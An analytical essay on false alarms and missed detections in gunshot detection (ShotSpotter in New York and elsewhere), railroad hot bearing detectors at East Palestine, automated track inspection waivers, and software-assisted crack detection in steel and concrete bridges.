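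The police department replied that the confirmed share was the wrong measure because it reflects only the first investigation, and evidence may turn up later. The comptroller couldn't test this because the department doesn't track cases in which that happens. In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) argued that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there was no shooting, since revolvers keep their casings, people who shoot from cars leave casings inside, and victims and witnesses often leave or refuse to talk. The company enclosed recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it said, anyone could hear gunfire. Because the company chose the recordings, they could show that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but not how many.

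### How many alerts are false

National Highways can check its radar against video of the road, but a city seldom has a recording that shows whether anyone fired a gun. The false discovery rate therefore depends mostly on how unconfirmed alerts are counted. The table uses New York's figures for June 2023.

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | False alerts | Alerts counted | False discovery rate |
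|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 818 | 940 | 87% |
| Count them as true | 47 | 940 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 47 | 169 | 28% |

Leaving out unconfirmed alerts is fair only if false alarms are as common among them as among the rest. They are probably more common, because a false alarm is harder to prove than a shooting. A shooting may leave casings or a wounded person, while a backfiring car leaves nothing for officers to find.

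A police estimate cited by SoundThinking itself helps narrow the range. It puts the share of New York shootings that go unreported to 911 at 75% to 80%, so 20% to 25% are reported. Callers reported 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. If those 89 were 20% to 25% of the real shootings that set off alerts, there were 356 to 445 real shootings, and 53% to 62% of the alerts were false. This holds only if police treated every 911 call about a shooting as confirmation, as the comptroller's definition implies.

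A lower reporting rate would imply fewer false alerts. Edgeworth Economics cites research by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, published by the Brookings Institution in 2016, which found that about 12% of shootings in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. At that rate, about 24% of New York's alerts would be false. But Carr and Doleac counted shootings using ShotSpotter's own data, so every false alarm in it counts as an unreported shooting and makes the estimated reporting rate too low.

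Even with a false discovery rate of 87%, sending officers to every alert would make sense under the rule in the first section if missing a shooting were at least 6.7 times as bad as a wasted trip. Many people would put the ratio higher. But someone also called 911 about 89 of that month's confirmed shootings, and for those the alert could at best bring police sooner. Only 33 confirmed shootings had no 911 call. For each of these, officers answered about 25 alerts that they couldn't confirm or judged unfounded.

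### A contract that rewards false alarms

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. The formula divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the shootings that the microphones or reviewers missed. It counts every alert as a successful detection, including false alarms. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, a score of 78%. Sending another 165 false alarms would have raised its score to 90%.

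The formula also counts every alert, whether or not police confirm it, but counts a missed shooting only if police know that it happened. In 2022 Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, for a score of 88%. If police confirmed 13% to 20% of those alerts, as they did citywide in the better months that the comptroller sampled, ShotSpotter detected only 48% to 59% of the confirmed shootings. This calculation includes only shootings known to police, whether detected or missed, but the true rate may differ because police don't learn of every missed shooting.

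ShotSpotter fell short of the 90% target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings, and it moved and replaced microphones in Harlem. By early 2023 it was meeting the target in every borough.

If the company misses the target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. The police therefore have a financial reason to report misses but not false alarms. This gives the company a reason to lower its reviewers' threshold for classifying a sound as gunfire, and the one-minute limit may also lead reviewers to lower it. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls the claim that the company isn't contractually liable for false alerts "absolutely false". The company may be liable under other cities' contracts, but New York's formula doesn't penalize false alerts.

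The comptroller recommended a standard that accounts for unconfirmed alerts. The police said they were open to one but complained, fairly, that the auditors hadn't proposed any. A simple start would be to count only confirmed alerts as successes and to charge the company for unfounded ones.

### Tests with live fire

When testers fire guns at known times and places, they know which shots a system should detect, which police don't know in ordinary work. Max describes tests of ShotSpotter in 1997 and 2006, both before the company had its own reviewers, and a later test by the company. All three tested how well the system detected gunfire, but none measured false alarms. The company's test also didn't record how misses varied with distance to the microphones, building density or background noise.

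Max's office defends people whom prosecutors accuse using ShotSpotter evidence, so he isn't a neutral critic. But SoundThinking's own answer on false alarms is weak. On its page *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system*, the company answers the question about testing for false alerts with the 0.5% figure, which comes from complaints rather than a test.

A better test is feasible. Max points to a trial of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities, where organizations independent of the developer set out to measure both misses and false alarms. A city could test ShotSpotter by firing guns into bullet traps and setting off firecrackers and nail guns in several neighborhoods, without telling the reviewers when. This would show how often each harmless noise triggers an alert. To estimate the false discovery rate, the city would also need to know how common each noise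 is.

### Response times, guns and shootings

In June 2023, New York officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. That 98-second difference is much smaller than the five minutes that public data had suggested. The police said the real advantage is larger because people hesitate before calling. That is plausible, but the alert takes 43 seconds, so the advantage grows only if callers hesitate longer than that. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, objected that the alerts and calls weren't about the same shootings. Comparing response times for the 89 shootings that had both an alert and a call would address this.

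Results elsewhere are less favorable. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) summarizes research that found no meaningful effect on police response times in Detroit and mixed results in St. Louis.

Police recover few guns through street stops prompted by the system's alerts. In Chicago, 152 of the 50,176 alerts (about 0.3%) led to a documented stop in which officers recovered a gun. Officers may have found other guns without stopping anyone.

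Evidence that the system reduces shootings is also lacking. A study by Mitchell Doucette and colleagues, cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, examined 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Microphones usually cover only part of a county, so the study could have missed a local benefit. But Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn also found no significant reduction in crime in St. Louis. Police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% there, while 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30%.

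The drop in calls is worrying. People may stop calling because they assume that the microphones have already alerted police, just as a driver on the M1 assumed that cameras would detect Mrs Begum's car. If so, police will learn of some shootings only when the microphones detect them. The city also has fewer independent reports that it could use to count the shootings the microphones miss.

### Renewals, refusals and a referendum

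City auditors can obtain police records that the company doesn't control, and their reports showed that its accuracy figures reveal little about false alarms. But auditors depend on what the police record, and in Chicago 17% of alerts had no recorded outcome. Auditors also often lack the power to enforce their advice. New York's comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation, and the police disagreed.

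The comptroller, Brad Lander, later refused to register an extension of the contract, objecting mainly that it broke the city's procurement rules, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. The new price was $85,097 per square mile a year, or about $7.7 million a year for the 90 square miles covered at the time of the audit. If June 2023 was typical, the city would learn of about 400 confirmed shootings a year that nobody had called in, at a cost of about $19,000 each, not counting police time.

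Other cities were still renewing their contracts in 2026. Detroit's council approved a $2.1 million renewal by five votes to four (WRGA, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract, although Buchanan (2026) notes in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that there is limited data to show the technology is effective. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract had expired, but the microphones were still running in August while the city held new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*).

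Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter, but in November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The mayor was preparing to test a possible replacement. On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If the city tests the new system with firecrackers as well as gunfire before signing a contract, it will know more about false alarms than it did when it paid for ShotSpotter.

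## Overheated wheel bearings on freight trains

A railroad can take a suspect wheel bearing apart to see whether it was failing, whereas police often can't establish whether a gunshot alert came from an actual shot. Detection is also easier, because trackside detectors measure temperature and don't have to distinguish gunshots from firecrackers. Railroads still miss failing bearings. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, 41 minutes after a detector recorded a sharp rise in the temperature of one of its bearings.

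Thirty-eight cars derailed, and three tank cars of hazardous materials broke open. A fire forced about 2,100 residents out of their homes for five days, according to the accident report from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2024), which regulates railroad safety.

### From a warm bearing to a stopped train

Roller bearings let a railcar's axles turn freely. When the parts inside a bearing begin to rub, friction heats them and breaks down the lubricant, which increases the friction. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle overheats and breaks, and the car derails.

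A hot bearing detector uses infrared sensors beside the track to measure the temperature of the bearings at both ends of each axle as the train passes. The system subtracts the air temperature so that hot weather isn't mistaken for an overheated bearing. A bearing in good condition typically runs 20 to 25°F above the air temperature. The table shows the alerts that Norfolk Southern's system could raise in 2023.

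| What the detectors recorded | Type of alert | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | Absolute | Train crew and monitoring desk |
| More than 170°F above the air, up to 200°F | Non-critical | Monitoring desk |
| 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Non-critical | Monitoring desk |
| A rising trend over several detectors (code 853) | Non-critical | Monitoring desk |
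| A sudden rise since the last detector (code 953) | Non-critical | Monitoring desk |

An absolute alert goes to the crew as an automatic radio message without human review, and they must stop and inspect the train. The crew learns of a non-critical alert only if the desk, or someone the desk has told, contacts them.

One analyst staffed the desk on each 12-hour shift, working from home and watching alerts from the entire Norfolk Southern network. An 853 alert required the railroad to inspect the car. For a 953 alert, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations center. The procedure included no deadline for these steps, no inspection requirement and no instructions for what the operations center should do with the email.

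### The last three readings

The bearing that failed was on the 23rd car. Between 2:45 and 7:47 p.m. that day, nine detectors, the last at Sebring, measured it at 21 to 44°F above the air temperature, with no steady rise.

| Time | Detector | Miles since the last detector | Reading above air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | – | 38°F |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 10.8 | 103°F |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 19.2 | 253°F |

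The jump at Salem triggered a 953 alert. The analyst told FRA that they were dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains at the time and hadn't noticed the 953 alert.

At East Palestine, the detector recorded an absolute alert at 8:52:45, and the crew heard the radio message 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal, and the train derailed 64 seconds after the message. FRA, the railroad and the manufacturer later tested the detectors at all three places and found them working as intended.

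The system had therefore raised an alert in time, but the railroad had ranked it as minor and sent it to one busy person.

### Fire inside, 103 degrees outside

As the train passed the Salem detector, a security camera on a nearby building recorded flames and sparks coming from the bearing. The detector's reading at that moment was barely half the level for an absolute alert. (Norfolk Southern didn't own the camera and had no access to its footage before the derailment.)

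The detector measures only the temperature of the bearing's outer surface. Heat starts where the parts rub and takes time to spread through the steel, so the surface is cooler than the inside, and the difference is greatest when the inside is heating fastest. The reading is therefore least reliable in the last miles before a failure. A bearing whose surface is 103°F hotter than the air might just run warm or might already be burning, and no threshold on that reading alone can separate the two cases.

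Other kinds of measurement might help. Acoustic detectors pick up the noise that a flawed bearing makes, though FRA says they are newer and stand at only a few locations. Railroads are also installing trackside cameras that photograph passing cars so that software can search the pictures for damaged parts. The Salem footage suggests that even an ordinary camera could have helped if someone had examined the pictures within minutes. Such a system would have to distinguish a burning bearing from the sparks that brakes throw off, and one night's footage doesn't show how often it would confuse the two.

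### What would have stopped the train

The industry's most visible response has been to lower the temperature thresholds for action. The six biggest railroads agreed to stop a train whenever a bearing is measured at more than 170°F above the air temperature, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), their trade group, also lowered the threshold at which a railroad must take a car out of service, from 200°F to 170°F. AAR (2026) says the change catches overheating earlier while "avoiding excessive false positives", because it applies only if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. AAR does not report the number of extra stops.

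This wouldn't have helped at East Palestine. The bearing went from 103°F to 253°F between two detectors, so no detector measured it between 170°F and 200°F. The threshold would have had to be below 103°F to stop the train at Salem.

A threshold that low could stop many healthy trains. The train had 149 cars with eight bearings each, or 1,192 bearings, and it passed 39 detectors between its origin and the derailment. If every car made the whole trip, the detectors took about 46,000 readings. If one healthy reading in a million exceeded the new threshold, about one such trip in 22 would include a needless stop. At one reading in 100,000, more than one trip in three would. FRA's report doesn't give the rate at which sound bearings run that hot, although the railroads' own detector records should show it. A needless stop delays the trains behind, and a train this long, nearly 1.8 miles, can block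 several road crossings.

Stopping trains for a sudden rise in bearing temperature looks more promising, because the rise at Salem stood out much more than the temperature itself. Norfolk Southern already had an alert for such rises and would only have had to require an inspection. FRA concluded that the crew might then have found the failing bearing before the derailment. The 853 alert, by contrast, needed several readings to establish a trend, and the next reading after Salem came less than two minutes before the derailment.

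The number of needless stops this rule would cause depends on how often 953 alerts occur, and FRA gives no figure for that either. Under the cost rule in the first section, if a derailment were 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop (an invented ratio), stopping would be worthwhile when more than about one in 10,000 such alerts came from a bearing that would otherwise fail before the next detector. A railroad could estimate that share by checking what the next detector recorded after each past alert.

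The distance to the next detector also matters. If a detector records a temperature spike and the next one is five miles ahead, it may be reasonable to slow the train and wait for a second reading. At Salem, the next detector was 19 miles away, so waiting was much riskier. Norfolk Southern's procedure did not take this distance into account.

Closer detectors could also have helped, depending on the spacing rule. The six railroads promised an average spacing of 15 miles, but Fortune points out that the last three detectors already met this, with gaps of about 10 and 20 miles. A maximum of 15 miles would have put a detector near New Waterford, 14.9 miles past Salem. Another security camera there recorded the bearing glowing at 8:46.

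Based on the Salem and East Palestine readings, a detector at New Waterford would have measured roughly 205 to 230°F. That would have alerted the crew directly with more than four miles to go, which is probably enough to stop. A detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine would have measured perhaps 160 to 185°F, too low for a radio message under the 2023 settings but possibly high enough to stop the train under the new 170°F standard. These estimates assume that the temperature rose fairly smoothly, which may not happen in a failing bearing. Halving the distance between detectors would also roughly double the number of readings, and with it the number of false alarms at a given threshold.

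A second analyst might well have noticed the alert, and would have added no automatic stops. FRA thought the staffing level may have contributed to the accident. But the procedure still wouldn't have required an inspection, so the result would have depended on what the analyst told the crew and what the crew chose to do. Adding a second analyst would have been much more useful if an inspection had also been compulsory.

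### Thresholds without a regulator

FRA doesn't regulate trackside bearing detectors. The major railroads developed them without guidance on where to put them or when they should sound an alarm, according to Fortune. A railroad could therefore choose its own thresholds and decide which alerts reached a crew. The public has no targets or test results for bearing detectors comparable to those published for National Highways' radar.

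FRA has responded mainly with advice. In March 2023, it recommended that railroads review their inspection thresholds and consider analyzing trends in real time (FRA, 2023). Another FRA notice, in July 2024, repeated and extended this advice, stressing trend analysis and the need to establish and follow processes. The notices address the right weakness, but they are not binding.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make regulations, finished its own inquiry in June 2024. In a letter to the transportation secretary, the NTSB said one of the safety issues was that trackside monitoring failed to diagnose the hot bearing in time. Its investigators also wanted more study of how far apart detectors should be.

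*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), an article on Trains.com, reports a journalism center's finding that FRA had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The count isn't limited to recommendations about bearings, but it suggests that, for some time, the main changes may still be those that railroads make voluntarily.

It is hard to tell how much those changes have helped. AAR reports that the overall train accident rate fell by 14% in 2025, but the new removal threshold applied for only half of that year, and the rate includes accidents with many other causes. A count of bearings removed at 170 to 200°F, along with a record of what mechanics found inside them, would be much better evidence.

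### Machines that measure the track

Federal rules set detailed standards for track, including how often a person must visually inspect it, which is twice a week on many main lines. Railroads also run automated inspections, in which lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar measure the track's geometry (the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height).

In April 2025 AAR asked FRA to let its members cut visual inspections to twice a month if they ran the machines monthly. In its decision letter of 5 December (FRA, 2025), the agency allowed a cut to once a week. AAR had also wanted up to 72 hours to deal with most defects and 48 hours for the worst. FRA instead required railroads to protect trains from the worst defects as soon as they learned of them, and from the rest within 24 hours.

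A qualified person must review all the machine's data. Anything the machine flags counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds that it was an error, such as a gap in the rail at a crossing that looked like rails too far apart. Someone must then check each remaining defect on the track itself. This is a sensible default because doubtful cases get a physical check.

However, the 24-hour deadline starts running only when the reviewer validates the data. Before that, the letter requires the railroad to act "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours. An alert could wait unread, as the one from Salem did, without using up any of the 24 hours.

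To keep the reduced inspections, a railroad must have no more than 2 machine-found defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 of the worst kind, those bad enough to lower the track's speed class by two or more steps. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to the usual visual inspections until it meets both. The rule protects passengers and crews on badly maintained track, but it also rewards a railroad for finding fewer defects, whether because the track is better, the machine is less sensitive or the reviewer dismisses more alerts. New York's ShotSpotter contract had the opposite fault of rewarding extra alerts. FRA can run its own measuring cars over the same track and compare results, which is probably the best safeguard.

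### Counting what people and machines find

The railroads' strongest evidence is a two-year test by BNSF. Visual inspections alone found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while the machines combined with fewer visual inspections found 4.54, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. These figures are for geometry defects, which the machines are built to measure. The results show that people are poor at spotting such defects by eye, but not that it is safe to inspect less often for other kinds.

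The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), wants the machines to run more often but opposes any cut in visual inspections. It says that the machines can detect only 26% of track defects, but elsewhere on the same page it gives the figure as a share of the defects that human inspectors found. That share excludes defects that only a machine found, so 26% is too low as a share of all defects. BMWED is still right that the machines can't detect every defect, because a laser that measures rail position won't directly detect a rotten tie or a loose fastener.

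Mike Rush of AAR replies that if those parts stop working, the geometry will change and the machine will detect the change. That is true of some failures, but the geometry may not change until the damage is advanced. A monthly run also can't detect a washout that happens the next day. Norfolk Southern says inspectors would still go out after storms and floods. It also says that in its own 18-month test, inspectors used the time saved to find more of the problems that machines can't detect.

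Reports under the new waiver show that the two methods find mostly different defects. *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), from the union BMWED, gives CSX's figures for April 2026, before the railroad reduced inspections. Inspectors found 252 defects over 56,989 miles, none of them geometry defects. Machines found 60 geometry defects over 26,730 miles.

Inspectors who went to check couldn't find 33% of the defects the machine reported. If all of those were false alarms, the false discovery rate was about a third, which is tolerable when a false alarm only means a trip to measure some track. Some may have been real, because a heavy railcar pushes the track out of shape as it measures, while an inspector with a gauge often measures track with no train on it.

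BMWED also reports that in BNSF's southern territory, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157 in the first month of reduced inspections. Most of the difference could come from defects that the machines don't look for. BMWED's figures from BNSF's initial submission are more worrying. Human inspectors found at least 42 of the worst geometry defects, and the machines found 10. People inspect the track far more often, and some of the 42 may have developed between machine runs or been on sections that the machines don't cover. Even so, these are serious defects of the type that is supposed to need fewer human inspections.

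The union complains that BNSF and Union Pacific supplied summaries instead of the full measurements. Without the measurements, nobody outside the railroads can tell whether the machine missed a defect or the damage occurred after it passed. FRA's letter asks for "inspection records", which may or may not include the full measurements.

### A trial of fewer inspections

FRA has gone back and forth on this question. It approved test programs in 2018, refused Norfolk Southern a waiver in 2022, and convened a working group that met 11 times without reaching agreement. In October 2024, FRA proposed requiring regular machine inspections, though its *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) acknowledged that the railroads covered already did them at least that often. Several railroads in the earlier tests never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, so those tests revealed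 little about the effect of fewer visual inspections.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the five-year waiver as a chance to collect that evidence. In a July 2025 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), a group of senators had objected that railroads might become too reliant on the technology. They noted that the freight derailment rate had fallen by 18% the year before, under the existing inspection rules. The union supports bills in both houses of Congress that would write the twice-weekly inspection into law.

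Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026 and BNSF in April, and both have reduced inspections. By July, after CSX joined, the waiver covered nearly a third of the largest railroads' track miles, according to BMWED. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on lines that include the track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, where trains derailed on 11 August and 23 October. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it hadn't reduced visual inspections in the region. Fewer inspections therefore can't explain those derailments. Under FRA's rule, data from that track also can't show that fewer inspections are safe.

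FRA will consider further cuts after the first year. Derailments are too rare for one year of data to reveal a modest change in risk, so FRA will have to rely mostly on defect counts. It could learn more by keeping the second weekly inspection on a randomly chosen part of the waiver track. The defects inspectors found on that second visit would show what railroads are leaving in place for several more days on the rest of the waiver track.

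## Cracks in bridges found from inspection images

A crack can grow in a steel bridge for years before anything breaks, so inspectors have far more time to find it than the staff at a railroad's monitoring desk have to catch a hazard. *BridgeEQA* (2025), a paper on automating bridge inspections, explains that public highway bridges in the United States longer than 20 feet need a routine inspection at least every two years. A drone can take thousands of photographs of one bridge, and reviewers can spend days on them. Very few will show a dangerous crack, so the difficulty is staying attentive through so many pictures of sound steel and concrete.

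### How software marks a crack

Some models draw a box around each suspected crack. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, trained one on photographs that inspectors took over years of ordinary inspections. The software first shrinks any large photograph to 1,500 pixels on its longer side. It then picks out regions that might contain a crack, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and discards boxes that overlap. Its most common false alarm is a dark line.

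Other models label every pixel as crack or background. In *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) built one for concrete bridge decks in Japan. In training, they weighted crack pixels nine times as heavily as background pixels because they considered a miss more dangerous than a false mark. The software deletes any mark smaller than 4 square millimeters, since short stray marks would clutter the picture.

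The software in *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) also estimates crack width. At 41 places on real cracks, its estimates differed from caliper readings by 7.33% on average, provided the images were sharp enough. Murata and colleagues leave width to the inspector because, they argue, it depends on where along the crack one measures.

### Scores per pixel, per image and per crack

Suppose a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels shows a crack 500 pixels long and 2 wide. The crack fills 1,000 of the million pixels, so software that marks nothing would still label 99.9% of pixels correctly. If the software marks 600 of the 1,000 crack pixels, its detection rate per pixel is 60%, although anyone who looked at the marked picture would find the crack. If the photograph also shows a second crack, which the software misses, the software's detection rate is 100% per image, because it flagged the image, but 50%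 per crack.

Real results differ in the same way. On six test images, Murata and colleagues' software found only 53% to 70% of crack pixels but rarely missed a whole crack. They judged this by looking at the marked images, and six images are too few to estimate how often the software misses one. Kompanets and colleagues cite an opposite case, in which software scored about 90% for accuracy on images of concrete bridges but marked most surface irregularities as cracks.

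The rate per crack, broken down by length, is the one an agency needs, but it also depends on what counts as a hit. Kompanets and colleagues accept a predicted box if its overlap with the true box is at least 20% of the area the two cover together, or if at least 80% of either box lies inside the other. This standard is generous, but a reviewer only needs the box to show roughly where the crack is.

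### What inspectors find by eye

The Federal Highway Administration published the first large test of American bridge inspectors in 2001. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, a summary of the study from the Turner-Fairbank Highway Research Center, reports that 49 state inspectors each completed six routine inspections, two in-depth ones and two that followed their own state's procedures. The study concluded that inspectors doing in-depth inspections were likely to note widespread defects but unlikely to detect local ones such as cracks. According to *BridgeEQA*, expert inspectors usually agree to within one point when they rate a bridge's condition from 0 to 9. Two inspectors can still agree on a rating when both have missed the same crack.

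Purdue University later measured crack detection directly. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, hung steel specimens from a frame about 25 feet above the ground and sent up 30 working inspectors, one at a time, in a lift. The painted specimens had 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. The inspectors took just over four hours on average and knew they were looking for cracks.

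On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65%. The best found 60 and the worst 22. They also reported an average of 90 cracks that weren't there, ranging from 14 to 268, so about two thirds of the reports were false alarms. Some of these were "possible" cracks that the inspector wanted tested, which are reasonable to record but still cost money to follow up.

Some inspectors were better than others at telling cracks from scratches and rough welds. They didn't differ only in how readily they reported a crack, because those with more false alarms didn't also find more real cracks. Experience didn't explain the difference, since detection fell very slightly with years in the job. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, including one 3¼ inches long, but 23 of them found the smallest crack on the course.

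Inspectors did much worse in two other tests. Eleven inspectors looking from the ground, some with binoculars, found 4% of the cracks, though some cracks were impossible to see from there. Eleven inspectors found 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, but rust had grown over those cracks in a way that traffic would prevent on a real bridge. The 65% is probably optimistic for ordinary work, because cracks are much rarer there and people tend to miss more of the things they search for when those things are rare.

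### Reading a probability-of-detection curve

Engineers summarize such tests with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance that an inspection will find a crack of a given length. The usual method records each crack as a hit or a miss and fits a curve of the form

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = β₀ + β₁a.

Here a is the crack's length, and β₀ and β₁ are the numbers that best fit the results. Some versions use the logarithm of the length instead. For the Purdue inspectors, with length in millimeters, β₀ is −0.498 and β₁ is 0.0194. For a crack 50 mm (2 inches) long, x is −0.498 + 0.0194 × 50, or 0.472, which gives p = 62%. An inspector has an even chance of finding a 1-inch crack and a 90% chance of finding a 5½-inch one.

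Kompanets and colleagues fitted a curve to their software's results on 239 photographs and compared it with the Purdue curve and with one that the standards body DNV GL recommends for conventional inspection. The table gives values from all three curves.

| Crack length | Inspectors at Purdue | DNV GL curve for inspectors | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 50% | 41% | 70% |
| 50 mm | 62% | 57% | 81% |
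| 100 mm | 81% | 72% | 89% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 79% | 92% |

The software appears to do better than people on short cracks and to match the Purdue inspectors at about 150 mm. The Purdue curve is higher for longer cracks, but it is an extrapolation beyond 137 mm, the length of the longest crack in those tests.

The comparison favors the software, though. Its test photographs came from routine inspections, and the researchers chose those in which an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel. The test therefore included only cracks that inspectors had already found, and left out the ones they had missed, which an agency would most like software to catch. The markings may also have helped the software, and in some photographs in the collection inspectors had scraped off the paint at the crack's tips. A fair test would run the software on photographs of the Purdue specimens, whose cracks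 nobody has marked.

Kompanets and colleagues set the threshold very low, at a score of 0.01. The software then missed 10% of cracks and put false marks on 20% of images. They reason that a person can easily remove a false mark, while an undetected crack may endanger the bridge.

The camera's distance from the steel affects detection as much as the threshold does. The number of pixels per millimeter of steel is 1/(θd), where d is the distance in millimeters and θ is the angle that one pixel covers. A camera with a θ of 0.000125 radians captures 3 pixels per millimeter from 2.7 meters away but only 1 from 8 meters. Kompanets and colleagues fitted a second curve that accounts for this, and it gives a 76% chance of detecting the 50 mm crack from 2.7 meters and a 50% chance from 8 meters. Software that outperforms an inspector can therefore do worse than the inspector if a drone pilot keeps a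 safer distance from the steel, and the list of alerts would not show this.

### The fracture at Memphis

On 11 May 2021, inspectors found a fracture in the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi River at Memphis. The fracture was in a tie girder, one of the horizontal beams that stop the ends of an arch from spreading apart. The bridge stayed closed until 2 August. Repairs and follow-up inspections cost $10 million. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that the closure cost the trucking industry an estimated $2.4 million a day, or about $200 million in total.

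According to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process*, the engineering firm Michael Baker International filmed a fractured girder on the I-40 bridge with a drone in May 2019 while inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge. The girder was below them and wasn't part of that job, and the firm didn't find the fracture until 2021.

The Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT), which was responsible for the inspections, concluded that the crack had been visible since at least 2016. One lead inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and another person inspected it in 2018. ARDOT dismissed the lead inspector within days of the closure. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he said safety concerns about the inspection equipment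 had kept him from seeing the crack, and that ARDOT rejected this explanation.

ARDOT's director at first said that only one inspector had looked at the I-40 bridge girder between 2016 and 2020. The department's inspection reports showed otherwise, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022). The inspector in 2018 had never examined that part of the bridge before.

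Five inspections in a row are unlikely to have missed the crack by chance. If each had a 65% chance of finding it, the Purdue average, and the inspections were independent, all five would miss it only about once in 190 times. A fracture in a main girder should also be easier to see than most of the Purdue cracks. But the same person made four of the five inspections. Repeat inspections by the same inspector add much less protection, because whatever kept him from seeing the crack the first time could do so again.

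In its review, ARDOT also blamed managers, according to Equipment World. Employees had raised concerns about the lead inspector's work, but managers hadn't acted on them adequately, so team members felt they had no authority to question a lead inspector. The department didn't rotate its teams. Its reports also didn't show who had inspected which part of the bridge and when, so a supervisor couldn't have told from them whether anyone had looked closely at the girder. A separate federal assessment recommended a more qualified program manager, according to the television station WREG. Tudor (2022), in *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge*, counts 18 federal recommendations in all.

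The weld probably cracked within hours of its completion in the 1970s, on the inside face of the hollow girder, and an ultrasonic test in 1982 failed to detect the defect, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Photographs could not have shown the crack for most of the bridge's life because it had not yet broken through to the outside.

Software might have found the crack in the 2019 video if someone had run it on footage shot for another purpose. Michigan's transportation department has paid for a tool that could do this kind of work. *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing* (Attanayake, 2026) describes a program that can process large batches of the images already in the state's inspection database. Searching old images costs little and doesn't depend on what the photographer was looking for. Someone in Arkansas would still have had to act on an alert,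 though, and managers there had failed to act on warnings from their own staff.

### Inspectors with and without automated marks

In *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), six participants looked for cracks by driving a camera-carrying robot around a small arena. They found 60% of the cracks on their own and 90% when software drew boxes around suspected ones. All six did better with the boxes, and their average rating of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10.

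Kompanets and colleagues overstate this result by citing it as what "an inspector" achieved. The participants had learned to recognize cracks from sample images just before the test, and the cracks were on printed pictures stuck to barriers. Each person did one three-minute trial with the boxes and one without. They reported a total number of cracks, so counting a false mark could have offset a missed crack. The boxes may well help, but a six-person pilot can't show that they would raise a bridge inspector's detection rate by 30 points. Kim and colleagues say their pilot is too small to support conclusions about safety in operation.

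Even there, participants said that the false marks were distracting, and average frustration hardly changed, at 5.0 without the software and 4.8 with it. *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) reports another experiment, in which people on a simulated drone inspection had help that was 80% accurate. The study linked vigilance and gaze patterns to performance both with and without help, which suggests that training people to search unaided may not prepare them to check a machine's marks.

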